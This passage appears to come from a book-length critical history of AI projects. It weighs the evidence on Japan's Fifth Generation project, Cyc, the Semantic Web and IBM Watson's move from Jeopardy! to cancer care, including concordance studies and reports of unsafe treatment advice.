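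The engineering claim is largely true of the parallel machines. Bibel called the project "an outstanding success" and thought it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. But the goals had changed. ICOT planned each stage in detail at the end of the previous one, based on what it had achieved so far. This is a sensible way to run research, but it makes the later goals easier to meet. Translation, speech and pictures had been prominent in the announcement, and the project would have failed if it had still had to deliver them in 1992.

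The evaluators were also close to the people they evaluated. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979 and had lectured at the 1981 conference. At the evaluation workshop, speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials present to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro joked that the event was psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia." The evaluators' praise is therefore weak evidence, but their criticisms carry more weight because they had good reason to keep quiet. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware mattered less in the long run than the software, and some thought it had been a mistake to invest so much in it. All seemed to agree that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's special machines. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* adds that this kept other researchers from testing the results and offering early criticism.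 ICOT later did what the evaluators had asked, and Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) describe a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations.

The Fifth Generation project had a scientific purpose, but its planners also promoted it on commercial grounds. In the passages of the original announcement that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote, the planners promised to foster technology "for our own computer industry" and to give the country "bargaining power". This contradicts a later defence of the project in *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996), which argues that the government wanted to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive.

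The claim about training is more plausible, though nobody measured it well. The *New York Times* story mentions hundreds of engineers, "perhaps thousands", while Ishikawa says around 100. Both could be right if 100 was the staff at any one time, because companies sent their engineers to ICOT for about three years. Over ten years that would make 300 or 400 people. Thousands seems too many, unless it includes engineers who worked on the project inside the companies.

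Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT for a year, used his *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) to make the fullest case that it trained its engineers well. He wrote that ICOT introduced them to electronic mail, colleagues from rival firms and foreign researchers, and that an unusually high share of the engineers earned doctorates. Several became professors at major Japanese universities. But he gave no counts, admitted that a fair comparison with other Japanese laboratories was difficult and called his conclusions unsubstantiated. He also doubted that Japan needed a national project of this size to get such results. He would have preferred a permanent computer science institute, which could train the same kind of people without having to deliver advanced products by a fixed date.

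## Cyc and the Semantic Web: knowledge written out for machines

American companies responded to Japan's plan by founding a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project there called Cyc, short for "encyclopedia". ICOT worked mainly on making machines reason quickly, while Lenat wanted to give them knowledge to reason about. He aimed to overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and costly entry of knowledge by hand that also hampered ICOT.

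### A ten-year plan for common sense

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) announced that they would build a large knowledge base of facts, rules of thumb and methods of reasoning "over the coming decade". They wanted to fix two weaknesses of expert systems, which took too much labour to build and were brittle, meaning that they failed on problems their builders hadn't foreseen.

Lenat and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a rule for medical diagnosis. If a doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. The rule goes wrong when the patient lies or mishears the question. Any doctor knows this, but the program has no information about what a doctor, a patient or a question is. Lenat and colleagues replaced the rule's terms with codes, so that it read "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D", and pointed out that this made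 no difference to the machine.

With Cyc, the expert entering this rule would first have to connect its terms to the rest of the knowledge base, for instance by stating that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering. Cyc would already contain the conditions for both, such as that the listener understands the message and that the memory is accurate. By negating these conditions one at a time, it would list the ways the rule could fail, without the expert having to think of them. The patient might not have understood the question, might not have wanted to give the true answer or might have misremembered it.

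Lenat and his colleagues thought they had to enter such knowledge by hand, because the AI programs of 1985 could extract almost nothing from raw text, even from an encyclopedia on disk. The team planned to choose about 400 articles of different types from a one-volume encyclopedia and encode both what each article stated and what its writer assumed readers knew. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained workers would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. For example, someone adding Britannia metal would start from the entry for pewter. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, or 30 people working for five years.

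The first article the Cyc team tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. To interpret it, Cyc needed entries stating that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuel gets used up, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless coke were worth more. The team was surprised by how much of the unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. If the rate had stayed at two dozen per article, 30,000 articles would have required 720,000 new entries.

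The plan was unusually testable. It had a deadline, and for each of its eight goals the team explained how it would measure progress and what it would do if it failed. If the team couldn't represent one article of every type after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". But the plan didn't estimate the probability of success, which readers would have wanted to know. In 1985 the team conceded that it might "fail in some ways", but in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) the founder recalled starting out "knowing we had little chance of success".

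### When Cyc would start to read

Lenat argued that people had to enter the first knowledge by hand, because a program can't learn by reading until it knows enough to understand what it reads. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader takes "they" to mean the police. If the word is "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program has to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" refers to.

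Lenat concluded that people had to break the circle by entering about a million assertions. That would be enough for Cyc to start collecting more knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. In 1995, he presented this as the plan from the start, but the 1985 paper gives no such date and mentions machine reading mainly as a fallback in case the workers couldn't finish the encyclopedia.

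Around 1990 the team also shifted from encoding what encyclopedias contained to encoding what they left out because every reader already knew it. Lenat called this the "white space" in documents. It includes the knowledge that a person has to be awake to eat and that nobody can remember an event that hasn't happened yet. The change made sense because reference books already held encyclopedic knowledge, but it removed the target of 30,000 articles that outsiders could have used to judge the project.

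### How Cyc would reason about Wellington

Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions, formal statements that its programs can combine. Each assertion belongs to a context, which states the assumptions under which the assertion holds. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts. That is true among sighted people in decent light, but nobody can see a nose in total darkness, and a surgeon can see a patient's heart. Without contexts, these facts would contradict one another. When a program moves an assertion to another situation, it has to include any assumptions that the new situation doesn't share.

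Contexts could also keep apart two conflicting papers about scarrin, the invented kidney protein from the first section. One context would cover early-stage patients and the other late-stage patients. But somebody would first have to work out that the stage of the disease explained the conflict.

Cyc's first language recorded each concept as a form with slots to fill in, such as "colour: gray". This became awkward for statements about three or more things, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, and for beliefs about other people's wishes. The team therefore moved to a much more expressive form of logic. Suppose that Cyc has to make sense of two sentences that Lenat and his colleagues used as an example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Two of the rules it needs look roughly like this (simplified, with made-up names for the relations):

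```
(implies (reactsTo ?PERSON ?EVENT)
         (awareOf  ?PERSON ?EVENT))

(implies (awareOf  ?PERSON ?EVENT)
         (or (witnessed ?PERSON ?EVENT)
             (heardOf   ?PERSON ?EVENT)))
```

The first rule implies that Wellington was aware of Napoleon's death, because he reacted to it. The second implies that he either witnessed it or heard of it. (Japan's Fifth Generation project couldn't have written this rule directly in its logic programs, because the rule's conclusion offers two alternatives.) To witness the death, Wellington would have had to be on St. Helena. If Cyc also contains the facts that he was in Europe at the time and that nobody can be in two places at once, it can rule out that he witnessed the death and conclude that he heard of it.

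He must also have been alive when he heard it. Cyc also has a rule that people live for one continuous stretch of time, so if Wellington was born before Napoleon died and was alive to hear of it later, he was alive on the day it happened. Cyc has to infer that he outlived Napoleon and that the news reached him, because neither fact is stated in the two sentences.

Cyc can also explain why the news would have travelled. Famous people's deaths are widely publicised, and an old enemy would be particularly interested. If Napoleon's barber had died on St. Helena that day, Lenat and his colleagues wouldn't have expected Wellington to hear about it.

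Most such rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. The team first attached a numerical certainty to each assertion, but nobody knew the real probabilities. Builders of expert systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place of these numbers until one rule overrode another, which becomes unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now records only that one assertion is less likely than another.

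Cyc contains millions of assertions, and trying every combination would take far too long. Cycorp, the company that Lenat founded in 1995 to continue the project, therefore wrote special reasoning modules for common kinds of problem, more than 1,100 of them by the 2020s. One module might handle only categories that exclude each other. The modules share a workspace called a blackboard, where each posts its results for the others to use. Cyc also had a general module that could attempt any problem, but Cycorp switched it off in 2010 because it was so slow. As a result of this design, Cyc can miss a conclusion that follows from its assertions.

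### Forty years of progress reports

The predicted date for machine reading kept getting later. In 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported in *Cyc: A Midterm Report* that the project was on schedule to reach the transition to machine reading around 1995. In 1991 *Scientific American* reported Lenat's estimate that the transition would take about ten million facts. By 1995 Cyc had about one million, partly because the team had re-entered much of its work in the new language. Lenat still wrote that Cyc was moving toward the transition and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high".

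| Year | Assertions | Total effort | Expectation for learning by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First articles | 150 person-years planned for the encyclopedia | No date |
| 1990 | About 1 million | Not stated | Turning point around 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 person-years | Within the next ten years |
| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | About $60 million | All recorded human knowledge by about 2011 |
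| 2015 | 15 million | Not stated | "95%" of the way to the turning point |
| 2022 | About 30 million | 2,000 person-years and $200 million | No new date |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc", but added that specialist knowledge still had to be entered. In his last paper, published in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each assertion by hand before it was added to Cyc.

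The pace of entry is more informative than the missed dates. Lenat expected existing knowledge to make new knowledge easier to acquire. In 1995 the project had about 10,000 assertions for each person-year of work, and by 2022 it had about 15,000, an increase of only half. Entry took much less work after 2015, but by then Cycorp was working mostly for commercial customers, and business rules that a company has already written down are easier to formalise than common sense.

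These counts are a rough measure. Lenat considered the number of assertions misleading, because one good rule can replace many bad ones. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, but instead of a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", it had a single rule that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a type of the other. Still, if Cyc had learned to read, the count should have risen much faster than the payroll.

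### Tests and verdicts

Outsiders had few chances to test any of this. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of about a hundred everyday questions and got through only a few of them. In one demonstration, Cyc searched captioned photographs for "someone relaxing" and found three men in beachwear with surfboards. The caption didn't mention relaxing, so Cyc had to infer it. But this was the project's own demonstration on a small collection, so it shows little about how Cyc would do on other people's photographs.

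A more formal test came from Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. *Project Halo* (Friedland et al., 2004) describes how three teams, including one from Cycorp, each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus by hand. Their programs then answered exam questions that the teams had not seen, and all three scored about as well as the median student. Encoding the knowledge was the bottleneck, and it cost around $10,000 a page. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. The test covered a tidy subject with definite answers, so it was a poor measure of common sense.

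Researchers who tried to use Cyc found it difficult. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010), who studied ResearchCyc, a version for academics, reported that choosing the right context for a new assertion could take a trained specialist several minutes. Some contexts lay 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, although several organisations had run private ones.

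Cyc reached ordinary use in some narrow settings. From about 2007, medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for heart studies. A researcher typed a request such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve", Cyc suggested formal versions of its parts, and the researcher picked the right ones. Cycorp said it had to add about 120,000 assertions for the work, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in its general knowledge base. If the company's figure is right, this existing knowledge saved a lot of effort, but researchers still had to do the hardest part of interpreting a request, which was choosing between possible meanings.

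Verdicts on Cyc are usually harsh. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Marcus disagreed in a tribute just after Lenat's death in 2023, calling Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" but a ground-breaking experiment that "never fully gelled". He thought that whoever builds general AI will have to solve the problem Lenat chose.

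He pointed out that the company was still in business after almost 40 years, whereas Babylon Health, a medical AI firm once valued at about $2 billion, had just gone bankrupt after ten. He quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, calling the project the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could scale to significant portions of common sense. He also quoted Muktha Ananda, a director at Google, who said that Cyc had inspired her work on knowledge graphs.

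A tribute from a friend and co-author is bound to be generous, and the company's survival shows only that customers would pay for its services. Forbus's testimony is better evidence because he had used the work in his own research for decades, but it concerns Cyc's way of representing knowledge, which other people could borrow. Domingos was right about the central promise, since Cyc never became a system that learned by reading. Its known products relied on people to enter the knowledge and often to interpret the questions too.

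Lenat was also wrong when he wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle what "they" referred to in the sentence about the police. In 2012 researchers turned sentences of this kind into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that language models had scored above 90% on it by 2019, but doubted that the test had measured common sense as well as its designers had hoped. Even so, programs trained on ordinary text had learned to choose correctly without starting from a million hand-written assertions.

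### The Semantic Web

By the late 1990s, the web already had millions of authors. If they each labelled the facts on their own sites in a form that programs could read, a paid team like Cyc's in Texas would not need to enter them. Guha, who had left Cyc in 1994, helped design a language for these labels, the Resource Description Framework (RDF).

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, set out the idea with James Hendler and Ora Lassila in *The Semantic Web*, a 2001 article for *Scientific American*. In their story, Lucy and her brother Pete learn that their mother needs regular physical therapy, and Lucy asks her software agent to arrange it. The agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, finds well-rated providers within 20 miles of the mother's home that her insurance covers, and matches their free appointments to Lucy's and Pete's calendars, producing a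 plan within a few minutes. Pete objects to driving across town in rush hour, so his agent searches again and finds a closer clinic.

The authors wrote that such developments would bring significant new functions "in the near future". They gave no year or probability, so their forecast has the same fault as the vague ones in the first section.

RDF breaks knowledge into statements of three parts, a subject, a relation and an object. Each thing gets a web address as its name, so that two sites can refer to the same thing in the same way. Suppose that a drug regulator publishes the first of these statements and a kidney clinic the second (shortened here):

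```
drug:orvatine            blocks   protein:Q7
disease:kidneyScarring   raises   protein:Q7
```

A researcher could then join them with a query:

```
SELECT ?drug ?disease
WHERE { ?drug    blocks ?protein .
        ?disease raises ?protein . }
```

The words with question marks are blanks to fill in. Both conditions contain `?protein`, so the program looks for a drug and a disease connected to the same protein. It returns orvatine and kidney scarring, and it can do this even if the regulator and the clinic have never heard of each other.

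As with ICOT's rules, if the clinic had called the protein scarrin, the query would have found nothing unless somebody had published a third statement that scarrin and Q7 are the same. The Semantic Web has a standard relation for this, `sameAs`, which some query programs can follow. Biologists can often join data this way because curated databases such as UniProt give each protein a stable identifier and list its other names.

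Elsewhere `sameAs` was riskier. Strictly, a `sameAs` link between two things means that whatever is true of one is true of the other. Halpin, Hayes and colleagues found in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* (2010) that publishers also used it for things that were merely similar or closely related. A person might not mind, but a program that follows such a link will combine facts about two different things and draw false conclusions.

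### What websites and companies adopted

Site owners eventually labeled their data, once search engines gave them a reason to. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things such as recipes, events and products. A restaurant that used it might get its opening hours or star rating shown in search results. Guha, by then at Google, led much of this work. He, Dan Brickley and Steve Macbeth reported in *Schema.org* (2016) that 31% of a sample of 10 billion pages carried these labels, up from 22% a year earlier. Most of the labels help search engines display a page better, but few support a chain of reasoning.

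Wikidata, which the Wikimedia movement started in 2012, collects statements from volunteers and now describes more than 100 million items. If two sources give different birth dates for a composer, Wikidata can hold both, each with its reference, and editors can mark one as preferred. A program can therefore detect that the sources disagree, although a person usually has to decide which is right.

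The big companies built knowledge graphs, which are large networks of facts about people, places and things. Google's, announced in 2012, began with 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts, over 100 times the number of assertions Cyc had reached ten years later. Most of the facts were simple, such as the height of a mountain. Forbus told Marcus that knowledge bases with a billion facts are common in industry, but that Cyc can express a wider range of thoughts. Lenat's example was that Israel believes the United States wanted Yasser Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize. A short statement linking two objects can't easily express what one country believes another wanted. The companies were right to choose quantity over subtlety for answering common questions.

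Cycorp tried to add subtlety to the Semantic Web by offering OpenCyc, a free part of its knowledge base, as a common vocabulary, but few people built anything on it. The company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, partly because users were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc.

### Why Lucy's agent did not arrive

A clinic that published its open appointments in 2001 would have gained nothing until many patients had agents to read them, and patients had no use for an agent until many clinics published. Schema.org avoided this problem because the search engines already had users. No company had a similar reason to pay for everything Lucy's errand required. An insurer might prefer customers to use its own website, and a calendar contains private information that its owner won't share with just any program.

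Dishonest labels were another problem. In *Metacrap*, also from 2001, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people lie in their labels when they benefit from it, are too lazy to fill them in when they don't, and describe themselves badly even when they try. He also thought that no system of categories could be neutral, because people reasonably disagree about how to divide up the world. Search engines dealt with some of this by checking labels against the visible page and penalising cheats. A private agent looking for a physical therapist would have had to check the labels itself.

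The *Scientific American* story contains such a case. Pete's preferred clinic isn't on the insurer's list of physical therapists, but his agent assures him that its status has been "securely verified by other means". The story doesn't explain what those means are. Cross-referencing becomes difficult here because two sources conflict about whether a family will have to pay for treatment.

In *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006), Berners-Lee, Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall acknowledged that large-scale agents had not arrived, and argued that agents could flourish only once the standards were well established. That was a fair defence at the time, but the agents still didn't appear after the main query language became an official standard in 2008. The standards made it possible to join facts that somebody had already labelled consistently, but they couldn't give clinics and insurers a reason to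 do the labelling or keep it accurate.

Language models have since reduced the need for labels. A program that can read a clinic's ordinary web page doesn't need the clinic to label its opening hours, though it still needs permission to look at Lucy's calendar.

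## IBM Watson: from a quiz show to cancer care

In early 2007, while Cyc's staff were still entering assertions by hand, IBM researchers set out to build a machine that could answer questions from ordinary text. They named it Watson and tested it on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show where three contestants race to respond to clues on any subject. Contestants lose as much for a wrong response as they would gain for a right one, so a good contestant has to know when not to answer.

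The project's leader, Ferrucci (2013), recalls watching Watson defeat two champions on 14 January 2011, a month before the match aired. Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600. The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced that it would apply the technology to medicine.

### How Watson answered a clue

IBM already had a question-answering program, which four people had developed over six years. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that it got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team judged later systems by the share of clues they attempted and by their precision, the share of those attempts that were right.

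Precision depends heavily on how well a system can estimate whether its answers are correct. Suppose two systems can each answer 40 of 100 clues correctly. If the first can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its precision will be 40% however few clues it attempts. If the second can distinguish them perfectly, it could attempt 50 clues, including all 40 that it gets right, and reach 80%.

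Watson worked from a text store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. The team had added passages from related web pages in advance, because Watson couldn't search the web during play. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

Watson began by analysing the grammar of the clue. The word "he" in a clue marks the place where the answer belongs and suggests that the answer is a man. Other clues name the type of answer, such as "this maneuver" for castling in chess. The team found 2,500 such types in 20,000 clues, far too many to write special rules for each.

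Watson then ran several searches and found several hundred candidate answers, in this case including Nixon and Ford. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. For the rest, later steps usually could not select the right answer because it was not among the candidates, as with the missing kidney paper in the orvatine example. Watson also searched databases of formal facts like those of the Semantic Web, but it could simply look up the answer there for fewer than 2% of clues.

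A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson then searched again for each one, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. The search for Nixon found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 small programs then scored the evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the sentence, which couldn't separate Nixon from Ford because the sentence contains both names. Another compared who did what to whom, and it scored Nixon higher because the clue is about the man who received the pardon. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

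Finally, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined each candidate's scores into one confidence figure. If the highest figure was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, adds that the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind. All this took two hours on a single processor and about three seconds on the 2,800 or so that IBM used for the match.

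| Contestant | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier program, its surest answers | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's earlier program, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings during his 74 wins | 62% | 92% |

The human figures come from real games, in which a player could answer only after beating two others to the buzzer, so the shares in the middle column aren't strictly comparable.

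Watson could also handle some multi-hop questions, which require combining separate facts. One clue asked which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States was farthest north. Watson could split this into two questions, first finding the four countries and then comparing their positions to get North Korea.

The televised match is much weaker evidence than the table, which shows Watson's precision on more than 2,000 clues it had not seen before. Ferrucci and colleagues warned before the match that a few games couldn't measure a system's accuracy. Watson also had a mechanical advantage because it could press its buzzer within about eight milliseconds of the signal.

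Watson's most embarrassing mistake was answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The rules of the final round required an answer, and Watson's confidence in this one was only 14%. That was partly reassuring, because a user who could see the figure would have known not to trust the answer.

### What IBM and its partners promised

IBM had some reason to think Watson would work on other subjects. In 2008 the team adapted it in a few weeks to a standard research test of question answering, and its accuracy on that test rose from about 35% to over 60%. But the test, like the quiz show, consisted of factual questions with short answers, so the result was poor evidence that Watson would work in medicine.

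On 17 February 2011, IBM and Nuance, a maker of speech recognition software, announced a research agreement (*IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology*, 2011). They expected their first commercial products in "18-24 months", or between August 2012 and February 2013.

IBM met that date, though with other partners, the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering and the health insurer WellPoint. In early 2013 it presented what the hospital's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* called the first commercial products based on Watson. One was to suggest treatments for cancer patients, starting with lung cancer, and another was to help the insurer's nurses review doctors' requests for treatment. But two medical groups were only about to begin testing the cancer product. IBM had forecast that it would have a product to sell, which is much easier to achieve than improving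 care.

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, had larger ambitions. In September 2012, it announced its "Moon Shots" programme, which aimed to increase patients' survival significantly within a decade (MD Anderson, 2012). A year later, it announced that it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). Watson would power an Oncology Expert Advisor that read patients' records and the medical literature, suggested treatments and matched patients to clinical trials. The hospital would start with leukaemia. In November 2013, it told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) that doctors would "soon" be using the advisor.

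Rob High, the chief technology officer of IBM Watson, and Jho Low, whose foundation had given $50 million for the project, went further in Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson*. They believed Watson would "ultimately bring high-quality, evidence-based medicine to patients around the world". Like Berners-Lee and his colleagues, they gave no date.

### The $62 million project in Houston

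MD Anderson put the Oncology Expert Advisor on hold in late 2016, before doctors had used it in routine care. A University of Texas system audit of the project became public on 31 January 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the university's purchasing rules.

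The project had also kept changing. According to a *Forbes* article quoted by Best Practice AI, it moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned trials at two other hospitals never took place. ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* adds that the hospital switched to different software for its medical records. A system that depends on reading patients' records can't do anything useful until it is connected to the new software.

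The auditors looked at contracts and payments and cautioned readers not to take their findings as a judgement on the science. The audit is therefore good evidence of bad management, but it can't establish whether Watson gave good advice. IBM maintained that the system's advice was accurate and that the hospital could have put it into use. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reported university officials as saying that they were seeking partners to continue with this kind of computing and would not exclude IBM.

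### Did Watson agree with doctors?

There is more evidence on Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering. By July 2018, it covered 13 cancers and 230 hospitals used it, according to IBM figures reported in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

Most studies of the product measured concordance, which is how often it agreed with a hospital's own specialists. In a typical study, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) reviewed the records of patients whose treatment a team of specialists had already chosen, and looked up whether Watson classed that treatment as "Recommended", "For consideration" or "Not recommended". Studies usually counted either of the first two as agreement.

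The figures below for India, Thailand and the first Chinese study come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. The Shanghai figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients.

| Country | Agreement with specialists |
|---|---|
| India | Lung 96%, breast 93%, rectal 93%, colon 81% |
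| Thailand (new cases) | 80% overall, from 63% for ovarian to 95% for colon |
| China | Lung 97%, breast 79% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colorectal 91%, but 72% for stage II rectal |

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and found agreement in about four out of five cases.

Watson's rate of agreement with doctors rises sharply if treatments it lists as "For consideration" are counted. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a Korean study of 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer, found that Watson recommended the medical team's choice in fewer than half of cases. Including the treatments that Watson listed only for consideration raised agreement to nearly nine in ten. A system that lists many acceptable treatments will score well on this measure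 even if it gives a doctor little help in choosing among them.

More fundamentally, agreement doesn't show who was right. When Watson's recommendation matches the specialists' choice, they learn nothing new, though Watson might still help a doctor in a town without specialists. When the two differ, either side may be wrong, or both treatments may be reasonable. In the first Chinese study, the main reason for disagreement was that patients couldn't afford the treatment Watson recommended.

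Survival would be a better measure than agreement with doctors, but survival differences in old records are hard to interpret. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked at both in stomach cancer patients in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. Doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is frail, so patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice might live longer even if the advice made no difference. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without Watson and compare their patients' outcomes. By 2019 no study had shown that Watson for Oncology benefited patients.

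### The reports of unsafe advice

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published the contents of internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". An IBM health executive had presented the slides in the summer of 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*.

In the best-known case, Watson suggested bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage, for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the case was part of a test and did not involve a real patient. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, noted that no patients came to harm. Still, it was a serious failure of cross-referencing, because the bleeding was in the patient's record and the warning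 was on the drug's label.

According to the slides, Watson's training was largely to blame. IBM's engineers and the New York hospital had trained it on a few hypothetical patients and the preferences of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, rather than on the real cases and official guidelines that buyers might have expected. IBM had said that Watson's recommendations drew on data from real patients.

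The concordance studies therefore partly measured how closely doctors in Bangkok or Shanghai agreed with a small group of doctors in New York. In a remark from the documents that The Daily Beast reprinted, a doctor at a customer hospital in Florida told IBM, "We bought it for marketing." The figure of 230 hospitals is therefore weak evidence that doctors found the product useful.

### Why patients were harder than clues

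While building the quiz machine, Ferrucci's team ran more than 5,500 experiments on old clues with known answers. They could change one part of the system, test it on thousands of clues and quickly see whether it had improved. Cancer treatment has no such answer key. A doctor may wait years to learn how a patient fares and will never know how the same patient would have done on another drug. Using specialists' opinions as the right answers avoided this problem, but Watson could then at best learn to imitate those specialists.

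A patient's record is also much harder to work from than a quiz clue. Clue writers make sure a good player can work out the answer from one or two sentences. A patient's history may be spread over years of notes by different doctors, and an important test may be missing. Memorial Sloan Kettering began by training Watson on complete cases and planned to teach it to notice missing information later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Watson Goes to Med School*.

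Ken Forbus, who had used Cyc's representations in his own research, had pointed out related limits in 2012. He was writing with two other computer scientists, Larry Birnbaum and Doug Downey, in Northwestern University's *View from the Intersection*. They admired Watson and expected many organisations to build systems like it. But they called what it did "a kind of skim reading" and noted that its sources were mostly authoritative and that it answered each question separately. A doctor has to weigh conflicting studies, some of them bad, and revise the treatment plan when a new scan arrives.

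IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* pointed out that sometimes the literature doesn't contain the answer. IBM could have had Watson look for patterns in hospital records instead, such as a type of patient who does better on a certain drug. But doctors would have had good reason to distrust the results, since patients who get different drugs usually differ in other ways. MD Anderson's system therefore gave only advice that it could link to official guidelines or published studies, which specialists were likely to know already.

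Medical questions also need longer chains of inference. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's attempt to handle them. In one example, a 63-year-old man has a tremor at rest, an expressionless face and difficulty walking, and the question is which part of his nervous system is affected. Few documents will match the whole description, so the program has to connect the symptoms to Parkinson's disease and then the disease to the substantia nigra, a part of the brain.

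Errors also had more serious consequences in medicine. Watson reached 85% precision by not answering 30% of clues, and a wrong answer lost some money in a game. A doctor has a duty of care to every patient, including those who are hard to diagnose. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out within months of the match that 80% confidence was enough for a bet on *Jeopardy!* but left a one in five chance of a wrong diagnosis.

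### What worked, and the sale

IBM denied that its health business had failed. In its reply to an earlier STAT investigation, which appears in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the company said Watson was on an upward path. Its health division then had 7,000 employees.

Watson did better at narrower jobs. The Mayo Clinic used a version of it to match breast cancer patients to clinical trials, and reported in 2018 that enrolment had risen from 3.5 to 6.3 patients a month. The clinic had also added staff to screen patients, so the increase was not due to Watson alone. At the University of North Carolina, researchers ran a genetics version on 1,018 past patients. In 323 of them, it found potentially treatable mutations that the hospital's experts had not flagged, partly because relevant trials had opened since. This task is similar to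 the orvatine question because it connects a patient's mutation with a drug or trial described elsewhere. An expert can also check each suggestion quickly.

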